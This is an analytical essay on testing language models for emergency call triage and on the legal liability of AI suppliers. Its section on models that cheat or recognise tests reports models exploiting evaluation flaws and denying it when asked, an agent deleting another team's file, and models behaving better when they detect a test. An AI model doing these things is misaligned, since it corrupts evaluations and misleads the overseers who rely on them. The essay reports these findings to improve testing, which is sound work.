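One problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 27% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy,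 so results on these questions would not predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. Written medical cases may have a similar flaw, since they usually include the facts that matter, which a frightened caller may leave out.

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues used a popular benchmark of simulated customer service, they dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

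For some high-stakes tasks, nobody can write an answer key to test a model against. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which five language models ran simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones would be hard to measure for the same reasons. Experts can score how aggressive a decision was, but they often disagree about whether it was mistaken, and there are too few real crises to check the scores against. A developer could hardly calculate an error rate for such a use, let alone show that it is low enough.

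### Consistency

Most benchmarks report an average over tasks, often after running each task only once. The ambulance service needs the model to handle each call correctly the first time, and an average can hide how often it would do so.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Many failed attempts ended normally after the model had made valid changes to the records, so someone who read only its final message might not notice the error.

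These results are less bleak than they look because Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in about half of the tasks. It got nearly half of them right 20 times in a row, which would almost never happen with any task if it had the same 66.5% chance on every one. A developer that can identify the unreliable tasks in advance may be able to restrict the model to the rest instead of refusing the customer. Restrictions help much less when failures are spread unpredictably across all tasks.

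Rabanser and colleagues tested for this kind of predictability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, five times per task. They also reworded instructions and introduced technical faults. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Models handled technical faults fairly well but could still fail when the same request was phrased differently, which is worrying for a system that takes requests from the public. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on one of the two benchmarks it was not noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The overall reliability score depends on how the researchers chose to combine their measures, as they acknowledge, and two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do.

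Newer models still differ widely in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15. A programmer who can try several times and check the results might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a dispatcher who gets one answer during a call would be better off with GPT-6 Astra. Coding results may not carry over to triage, but the same comparison is easy to run on emergency calls.

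### Testing the model with its users

Even a perfectly consistent model can fail once it is connected to other software and to people. In the ambulance service, the model would receive any transcription errors, and dispatchers would decide what to do with its ratings. If they overrule half of its misses, the system is safer than the model alone. But if they come to trust it and stop listening for signs of an emergency, the system could be worse than the dispatchers were on their own. Testing the model alone cannot show which of these will happen.

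Clinical evaluations often leave this part out. *READY or Not* (2026) studies whether AI systems qualify for use on clinical cases, and its design is careful in most respects. A system handles a case alone if its score for that case is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a human reviewer. The researchers choose the threshold on one set of cases, then apply it unchanged to 375 new ones. They calculate a 95% lower bound on how often the system succeeds when it acts alone, but the analysis relies on an assumption for the cases it passes to a reviewer. The number of cases is also small for a life-and-death use. If a system handled all 375 alone without an error, its true error rate could still be 0.8%, which in the ambulance service would mean about 1,600 missed emergencies a year.

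The service could test the model further in two stages. It would first run the model on live calls without showing dispatchers its ratings, which would provide realistic conditions at no risk to callers. If the model met the limit, the service would then show the ratings to some dispatchers and compare their missed emergencies with those of colleagues who did not see them. This second stage would put callers at some risk, so it should start with a small group and a rule for when to stop.

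### Models that cheat or recognise tests

A model can also get a good result without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute points out that a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6-Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Most models did not admit cheating when asked afterwards, so asking a model whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

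In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

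An agent that manages an ambulance queue could do something similar. If the service judges it by how few calls are waiting, it could shorten the queue by underrating real emergencies. A model that only rates transcripts has far less opportunity to cheat. Gray Swan's figures come from general scenarios, so they don't show how often a model would cheat in the service's dispatch room, but they are a good reason to check some models much more closely than others.

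Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. deVadoss gives a formula for the effect. Suppose a model really misses 1% of emergencies, recognises 80% of test calls as tests, and avoids 90% of its usual errors on those. Its measured miss rate would be 1% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28%. Testing more calls of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. He proposes picking a random sample of real calls in advance, keeping the selection secret, and grading those calls afterwards. The silent trial in the ambulance service could work this way, provided nothing in the calls marks it as a trial.

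### Who should test what

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the duty to assess an AI system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They have hacking tools in mind, and conclude that the duty belongs to the company that builds the software around a model, which current regulation does not clearly cover. They cite Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who found that companies in a chain of AI suppliers see little beyond their direct suppliers and customers. The Ohio 911 centre was in that position.

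For the ambulance service, this argument supports dividing the testing. The developer should test properties that vary little between customers, such as whether the model is consistent, handles rewording, cheats, or can identify when it is likely to be wrong. It should repeat those tests for each new version and give customers the results, since only the developer knows in advance that a new version is coming. The service, or the company that builds its call-sorting software, should run the test on local calls with real dispatchers, because only they have access to both. If the developer's engineers set up the system, the developer shares control of it and should share responsibility for the local test.

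The developer can insist on a local test without running it. If the service cannot or will not test the model on its own calls, nobody knows whether the model is fit for the job, and the developer has a good reason to withhold it or offer it only for lower-risk work. Neither company should make the final decision on which calls count as misses, since both want the sale to go through. deVadoss warns that a deployer who controls the grading can corrupt even a well-designed audit, so the service should pay outside clinicians to grade the calls.

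### Test records as evidence

Test results also show what a developer knew, and when. Many developers release a model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives its publication date, 17 November 2026, and logs later changes. Its capability assessments cover biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These differ greatly from sorting emergency calls, so such a card would prove little about what the developer knew of the model's ability to do triage. It could be stronger evidence if it described a general weakness, such as misleading users when the model cannot finish a task.

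Internal reports are usually more specific and more damaging. Timberline's memo about its bidding software described the bug seven weeks before Mortenson placed its order. In the ambulance case, a report of two misses in 1,500 calls would prove the developer knew that the model could miss emergencies, but not that it was unfit, because the true miss rate could be above or below the limit. A note that both missed calls were strokes, and that nobody could explain why, would be much worse for the developer. If only 100 of the test calls were strokes, the true miss rate for strokes could be about 6%.

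Test records can also support a refusal. When Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, test results would have been the best evidence for that claim.

But if test records can be used against a developer, it may be safest not to test at all. Suppose two companies sell equally bad triage models. One tested its model and has records of the strokes it missed, while the other never tested. If a patient dies, the more careful company has more to explain in court, when it should have less.

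The law can reduce this advantage by treating some kinds of ignorance as knowledge. Under the False Claims Act, which covers claims on government money, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard both count as knowing. Such a rule would leave a developer in a weak position if it cancelled its tests after receiving complaints from two other ambulance services, but a developer that never tested and had no warning signs would be harder to hold liable. A court can still ask what a careful supplier would have found out, but only if someone sues for negligence.

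Legislators can also require tests directly. The EU's AI Act obliges suppliers of high-risk systems to test them and manage their risks. Riegler and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these duties, to December 2027 for the group of uses that includes emergency calls. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that the guidance is voluntary.

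Outside testers also weaken the incentive, because once Gray Swan has published a model's cheating rate, neither the developer nor its customers can stay ignorant of it. This works only for weaknesses outsiders can test. They can buy access to a model and try it on general tasks, but they do not have the ambulance service's calls or the developer's complaint files. For weaknesses outsiders cannot test, the service's best protection is to refuse to buy a model without test results, so that a developer without them loses the sale.

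## Deciding whether a warning is enough

Suppose the developer gives the ambulance service its test results, which show that both missed emergencies were strokes. The service reads them and still wants the model. American law often treats a supplier that has warned clearly as having met its duty. But this warning went to the service's managers. Callers who have strokes will never see it, and the dispatchers who answer them may not be able to use it.

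### Three rules for suppliers of dangerous things

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that many judges follow, has three neighbouring rules on supplying a "chattel", or movable object, that may hurt people. A supplier who breaks one of these rules owes damages for physical harm. All three protect bystanders as well as users.

Section 388 contains the ordinary duty to warn. A supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that a thing is likely to be dangerous for the use for which it is supplied, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. As quoted by the Illinois Appellate Court (2011), the section lets the supplier tell users about either the dangerous condition or "the facts which make it likely to be dangerous". So the developer can warn about missed strokes without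 understanding why its model misses them.

An official comment, which the court quotes in *Ellis v. Moore*, generally excuses the supplier from describing what "a mere, casual looking over" would reveal. This exception is little help to the developer, because a demonstration on a dozen calls would not reveal a weakness with strokes. Under another comment, warning the buyer alone is enough only if the supplier has good grounds to expect that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it.

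Under section 389, even a full warning to the buyer does not protect a supplier who knows, or has reason to know, that nobody is likely to make the thing reasonably safe before using it in a way the supplier should expect. The supplier is still liable to people who are hurt and did not know of the danger. Suppose the ambulance service says it will send every low-rated call straight to the nurse line, with no second check. The developer then has reason to know that nobody will catch the missed strokes, so its warning to the service would be no defence against a caller's claim.

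This is probably the closest the common law of accidents comes to a duty to refuse. The developer may still sell the model, but disclosure no longer protects it from paying for the harm.

Courts rarely use § 389 and cite it far less often than § 388 or § 390. The same Restatement introduced § 402A, which made sellers strictly liable for defective products. Someone who loses a hand in an unguarded machine can usually prove that the machine was defective more easily than they can prove what the seller expected the buyer to do. Plaintiffs have also tried § 389 in unpromising cases, including one against a brewery over a collision with a driver who had allegedly drunk too much of its beer. A developer is unlikely to face many lawsuits under § 389, but the rule describes the developer's position in the ambulance case better than § 388 does.

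Section 390 makes a supplier liable if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient, because of youth, inexperience or some other cause, is likely to use the thing in an unreasonably risky way. Courts want evidence about the particular recipient. In *Mele v. Turner* (1986), the Supreme Court of Washington rejected a § 390 claim against people who had supplied an ordinary lawn mower to an 18-year-old college student, because nothing suggested they had reason to expect him to misuse it.

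Most ambulance services have little experience with language models, so inexperience alone would hardly give a developer reason to know that a service will misuse one. It would be different if the developer knew that this service had switched off human review on an earlier system. A developer that hosts its model also keeps supplying it after the sale and may see how the customer uses it. If the developer's logs show dispatchers accepting every rating within a second, the developer arguably has reason to know about the misuse from then on.

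A hosted model is not a movable object, so a court would have to extend these rules by analogy. The newer Restatement (Third) raises a similar problem for product liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. The definition also lets courts include other things that sellers distribute in much the same way, and its drafters gave electricity as an example.

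### When responsibility passes to the buyer

Several doctrines let a supplier leave safety to a buyer who knows enough. Under the sophisticated user defence, a supplier need not warn people who know of a danger or should know of it from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said he had inhaled the toxic gas that a common refrigerant gives off when heated. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him, because technicians with his training could be expected to know about the gas.

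The defence depends on knowledge of the particular danger. Dispatchers know that strokes are hard to recognise over the phone, but they can't infer from this that a certain model classifies slurred speech as drunkenness, if it does. The developer can tell them, and its position is much better if it does so.

Informing the managers may not be enough. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court considered a supplier that had sold asbestos to a manufacturer with long experience of it. The court held that such a supplier must show that it actually relied on the buyer to warn the people who would be exposed, and that this reliance was reasonable. An AI developer would find this hard to show if it never asked whether the service planned to warn its dispatchers.

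Drug makers have a related defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. They can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and weighs the risks of each prescription. An ambulance service, by contrast, decides once to buy the model and then uses it for everyone who calls. A dispatcher does consider each caller, but has perhaps a minute to do it.

Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, argue that this defence should fail if the supplier's own marketing discourages professionals from checking. Their example is a lawyer who lost his fee after a legal research tool fabricated quotations. They would treat his failure to check as a reason to divide the liability between him and the supplier, not to excuse the supplier. Their main proposal goes further and would make suppliers of such tools strictly liable for a defective design where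 a feasible alternative fabricates nothing. It is far from clear that any language model meets that standard on open-ended research, but the argument about marketing does not depend on it.

The component supplier doctrine may matter most to developers of general-purpose models. The maker of a sound part is usually not liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it. Otherwise, a maker of switches or steel would have to study thousands of uses to warn about each one. Under § 5 of the Restatement (Third), the maker is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective. The maker of a general-purpose push-button switch can still be liable for not warning a buyer that metallic dust from the buyer's machine could make the switch stick.

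A developer that sells access to a model through a website and knows nothing about the ambulance service is like a steelmaker. Once the developer has tested the model on emergency calls and found that it misses strokes, the main reason for protecting the developer is gone, because it no longer has to spend anything to discover the danger. If its engineers write the model's instructions and set the threshold for the nurse line, they are participating in the integration.

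### Safety features that the buyer declines

Often the developer can offer a safer version of the model, but the customer prefers the cheaper or faster one. Two American court decisions about machinery reach opposite conclusions on whether the supplier can leave this choice to the buyer.

In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a young worker crushed his hand in a power press that had no guard. Havir, the manufacturer, argued that buyers customarily installed the safety devices. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to leave such an important step to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". It held that a manufacturer must fit a guard if the machine is unreasonably dangerous without one and fitting it is feasible. The court sent the case back for trial.

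In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus reversed into a driver in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounds when a bus reverses. The employer knew about it but did not want it, because the yard was in a residential area and neighbours already complained about noise. New York's highest court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three things are true:

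- The buyer is thoroughly knowledgeable about the product and its use, and knows that the feature is available.
- There are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without it.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it in the buyer's own circumstances.

The manufacturer won in *Scarangella*. The decisions are more consistent than they first seem, because an unguarded press endangers its operator on every cycle, while a careful driver can reverse a bus fairly safely. But in both cases the injured person had no part in the purchase. *Scarangella* lets the employer's knowledge defeat the worker's claim, which is easier to accept if we assume that employers bear much of the cost of injuries to their staff. But an ambulance service may bear very little of the cost of a missed stroke.

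Suppose the developer offers a version of its model that makes dispatchers ask about face, arms and speech before they send anyone to the nurse line. The service declines this version because it adds 20 seconds to each call. The developer might satisfy all three conditions on a non-emergency line, but on an emergency line it would struggle to meet the second. It would also struggle to meet the third unless the service had tested the model on its own calls, because a service that does not know how many strokes it would miss cannot weigh them against the 20 seconds.

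Under the Restatement (Third), a supplier that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should generally do so rather than give a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. For AI, this means developers should first consider restricting a use, then warn about the risk that remains.

### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these ideas to a system that drives a car under human supervision. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

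The owner's manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software also worked on the two-lane country road where McGee crashed. After a fatal accident in 2016, federal crash investigators had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla did not respond to the investigators' report. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac had already restricted its comparable system this way.

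Tesla also had evidence about this particular driver. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He could restore it by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. This resembles the situation § 390 describes, though the plaintiffs sued over defective design and inadequate warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer suspension would have prevented the crash.

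Tesla's dashboard told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Judge Beth Bloom held that these messages were more like instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee never read it. Under Florida law, that would normally have ended the claim, but the plaintiffs had evidence that drivers could not easily find the warnings on the car's touchscreen. Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read them.

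McGee also admitted that he knew he was responsible for driving. Bloom did not think this settled how much McGee knew about the danger. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and a person can accept responsibility for a task while badly overestimating the help they are getting. Many AI contracts require a human to review every output. That requirement makes the dispatcher responsible for the decision but gives the dispatcher no information about what the model gets wrong.

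A developer should also compare its warnings with its advertising. Tesla's chief executive said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Partly because of statements like this, Bloom concluded that a jury could find the danger was not obvious to an ordinary buyer.

The order also affects bystanders' claims. Florida courts let people who never used a product sue over a failure to warn its user. But Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. An injured caller in Florida could therefore claim that the developer failed to warn the ambulance service properly, but probably not that it negligently misled the service.

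The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

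The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, that the industry did not customarily restrict such systems to certain roads, and that everyone knows drivers must watch the road. They add that manufacturers will offer fewer safety features if including one makes them liable for leaving out others.

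The brief's best argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, so the claim depends on the less certain idea that he would have been more careful without it. The argument from custom is weaker if one manufacturer had already done what Tesla said was unusual. The brief also cites a CNBC article whose headline suggests that warning labels "may be pointless". If that is right, it is a reason not to demand more labels, but it also makes a product harder to defend by pointing to how many it had.

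Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Even if Tesla wins, the facts will remain a clear example of a supplier that wrote down where its system should not operate and then let it operate there.

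### Whether people heed warnings about automated advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Those with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

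Students in a simulator have less at stake than dispatchers. But Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions and numerical estimates. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, others with uncertain passages highlighted or without a direct answer. These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not make them better at judging when to follow advice. An ambulance dispatcher who distrusts all of a model's ratings equally would get little benefit from it.

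Warnings about a particular answer seem to work better. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues had a fictional search engine answer medical questions. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. This only works if the model expresses doubt about the answers it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not noticeably better at this on one of their two benchmarks.

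Changing how people work with the model may help more than telling them to be careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 people who received AI advice about healthier meals. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. They also liked these versions least. An ambulance service could ask dispatchers to rate each call before they see the model's rating, though busy dispatchers might ask the service to remove the step.

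None of these experiments tested emergency dispatchers who had been told that a model misses strokes. But the results make it unreasonable for a developer to assume that a warning in a manual will change what a dispatcher does on the five-hundredth call.

### When the only safe choice is not to sell

If a warning does not work and no redesign is possible, a supplier that might have to pay damages can avoid them only by leaving the market. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) did not reject every duty to leave the market, though developers sometimes hear that it did.

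Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller made by Mutual for her shoulder. A rare reaction destroyed more than half of her outer skin and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her about $21 million. Federal law barred Mutual, as a generic manufacturer, from changing the drug or its label. The federal appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that state and federal law would almost never conflict if leaving the market counted as complying with both.

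*Bartlett* therefore applies when federal law forbids the changes that state law demands. No general federal statute stops a developer from retraining its model, restricting it or warning customers about it. The decision also leaves open whether a state may hold a supplier liable for selling something too dangerous to sell when federal law does not address the matter. It could become important to AI companies if Congress created a federal approval system that fixed what a model or its documentation must contain.

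State courts are reluctant to condemn a whole type of product. The Restatement (Third) allows it when a product is very dangerous and has almost no value, and gives the example of an exploding cigar. A model that sorts most emergency calls correctly has too much value to fit that exception. A court would be much more likely to fault the developer for supplying it without a feasible restriction.

### AI models as products

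Much of this law applies only if a court treats AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

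European law is clearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

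According to the directive's preamble, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect. A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person either. The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but not if the defect comes from the finished product's design. A developer could use this defence if a software company took a sound model and set the threshold for the nurse line badly. The developer would be more exposed to liability if it had supplied the model for emergency calls knowing that the model underrated strokes. The directive does not apply in Britain, where it is doubtful whether software supplied without a physical object counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

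### A test for warnings

A warning is enough when it reaches someone who can recognise the dangerous case in time, has the power to act, and is likely to do so. The developer has to check this for each group that might receive the warning, because a warning that helps one group can be useless to another.

If the ambulance service's managers learn that the true miss rate may be as high as 0.42%, they can reject the model, keep it off the emergency line or pay for a second check. Dispatchers can do very little with an error rate. Suppose half of all calls need an ambulance and the model misses 0.2% of those. About one in every 500 calls it rates as less urgent will then be a real emergency. A dispatcher who knows only this must either recheck all 500, which removes most of the model's benefit, or accept the ratings.

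A warning that the model underrates strokes is much more useful to dispatchers, because they can ask whether the caller's face is drooping, but only if the service gives them time to ask. Callers cannot act on the warning, even if a recorded message tells them that software is listening, because someone having a stroke cannot be expected to ring a different ambulance service.

The developer should ask the service who will receive the warning and what that person will do differently on the next call. If the answer is convincing, the developer can supply the model and leave the choice to the service. If there is no good answer, the developer should restrict the model so that safety does not depend on the warning, for instance by letting the model move calls up the queue but never down. If the service rejects the restriction and has nobody to catch the errors, the developer is in the position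 § 389 describes and should decline the sale.

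## Selling to a government: the False Claims Act

If the ambulance service is a public body, a developer that hides its model's failure to detect some strokes may be liable to the government as well as to injured callers. The False Claims Act lets the United States recover three times what it lost through a knowingly false claim for its money, plus a penalty for each false claim. Congress passed the Act in 1863 after contractors cheated the Union army with defective weapons and sickly mules, so it has covered unfit goods from the start. Because the Act protects public money, the government can win without showing that the model hurt anyone, but the family of a caller who died gets no compensation under it.

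Insiders start many of these cases. Lawyers call a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf a relator, and the case a qui tam suit. A successful relator usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Whistleblower Receives $850,000 for Alleging Defense Contractor's Cybersecurity Shortcomings*. At an AI company, the relator might well be someone who ran the capability evaluations.

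### What the government must prove

Liability under the Act requires a claim for payment. The claim can be an invoice to a federal agency, but it can also go to someone else who pays it with federal money. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), electrical contractors had rigged their bids for public works around Pittsburgh. Their contracts were with local authorities, but the Supreme Court applied the Act because federal grants paid much of the cost. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two asphalt companies that paid $30 million over allegations that they skipped required tests and gave Ohio's transportation department data copied from earlier submissions. Federal money had helped pay for the state's roads.

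So the Act could apply to the ambulance service if it bought the model with a federal grant. If it used only city money, the developer would need to check whether the state has its own false claims statute, as many do.

The claim must also be false. The clearest case is an express falsehood, such as certifying that the model met the contract's limit of 0.2% missed emergencies when it did not. If a developer lied to win the contract, every invoice under it can also count as a false claim, even if the amounts billed are correct.

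Silence is harder to judge, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Medicaid had paid for a young woman's treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. After she died, her parents sued, alleging that the clinic broke state rules on licensing and supervising its staff. The clinic's bills used codes for particular kinds of therapy and professional, but did not mention that the staff lacked the qualifications. The Court held that such a bill can be false if it makes specific representations about what the supplier provided and the supplier's silence about breaking a requirement makes those representations misleading half-truths.

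The wording of an AI developer's invoice could therefore matter a lot. A developer that bills for "Emergency call triage, March" is arguably representing that its model can do triage. If it instead bills for "API access, 40 million tokens", a measure of how much text the model processed, it says almost nothing about what the model is good for and could argue that its invoices misled nobody. That argument wouldn't help if the developer had lied to get the contract.

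The government must then prove scienter, the state of mind a statute requires, which here means actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. For some years companies could avoid liability by finding a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule that made their claims true, even if they had not believed that reading when they sent the bill. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). The defendants were retail pharmacies that had to charge government health programmes their "usual and customary" prices. They allegedly reported their list prices, though many customers paid less. A lower court had sided with the pharmacies because the phrase was open to interpretation. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that scienter depends on what the defendant knew and believed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme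 Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) describes the rejected test as whether the defendant's interpretation was objectively reasonable.

This rule makes internal evaluations important evidence of what a developer believed. Suppose the contract calls for "high accuracy in identifying emergencies", and the developer certifies that its model meets this term. A month earlier, its evaluation team had written that the model should stay off emergency lines until somebody fixed the problem with strokes. That report is evidence that the developer did not believe its own certificate. Its lawyers could later argue that the model rates 99% of all calls correctly, which is high by any ordinary standard, but a reading they found afterwards would not undo that evidence.

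An evaluation can also protect the developer. If the team concluded in good faith that the model met the contract term, and explained why, the developer has evidence that it honestly believed this, even if the team was wrong.

The law is less clear when the evaluation team knows about the strokes and the people who sign the certificate do not. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a jury may not find that a company knew its claims were false merely by adding together what different employees innocently knew. This seems to protect a developer whose sales staff never read the test reports, but it should not protect one that keeps the reports from them on purpose. A company that sees a substantial risk that its claims are false and avoids finding out is deliberately ignorant.

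The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. Manatt's *False Claims Act* notes that the Court in *Escobar* called this standard "demanding". If a contract for health services requires the supplier to use American-made staplers, breaking that rule would hardly ever be material. The Court contrasted this with an order for guns that does not say the guns must shoot. Any reasonable supplier knows that the government cares whether they shoot, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A model that cannot safely do triage is much more like a gun that cannot shoot than a foreign-made stapler, as long as triage is what the government was buying.

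Finally, the government has to prove causation. A developer that sells through a software company doesn't invoice the government, but the Act also covers anyone who causes another person to submit a false claim. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing the claim and whether the claim was foreseeable. To recover damages, the government also has to show that it lost money because of the falsehood. In the 2025 SuperValu trial, the jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but the company won because the government had not proved a loss.

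### Suppliers accused of knowing

Toyobo, a Japanese company, made a fibre called Zylon for bulletproof vests. It sold no vests itself, so it was in much the same position as a developer whose model reaches the police inside another company's software. According to the Justice Department's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, the government alleged that Toyobo knew Zylon degraded quickly in ordinary heat and humidity, and that it published misleading data that understated the problem. When one vest maker recalled some of its products in 2003, Toyobo allegedly began a public relations campaign to persuade other makers to keep selling Zylon vests.

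Toyobo settled in 2018, and no court decided whether any of the allegations were true. The danger is better established, because in 2005 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, found that more than half of the used Zylon vests it studied could not stop bullets they had been certified to stop. The case suggests that a component maker can face a large claim without dealing with the government. It does not suggest that silence alone would have been enough for such a claim, because Toyobo was accused of much more than silence.

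The American company ATK sold the government flares that light up battlefields at night and burn at more than 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The contracts required the flares to survive a ten-foot drop without igniting, and the government alleged that ATK kept selling them although it knew they could not. ATK did not admit this, but in 2012 it agreed to a settlement of about $37 million, part of which it would provide by making the remaining flares safe.

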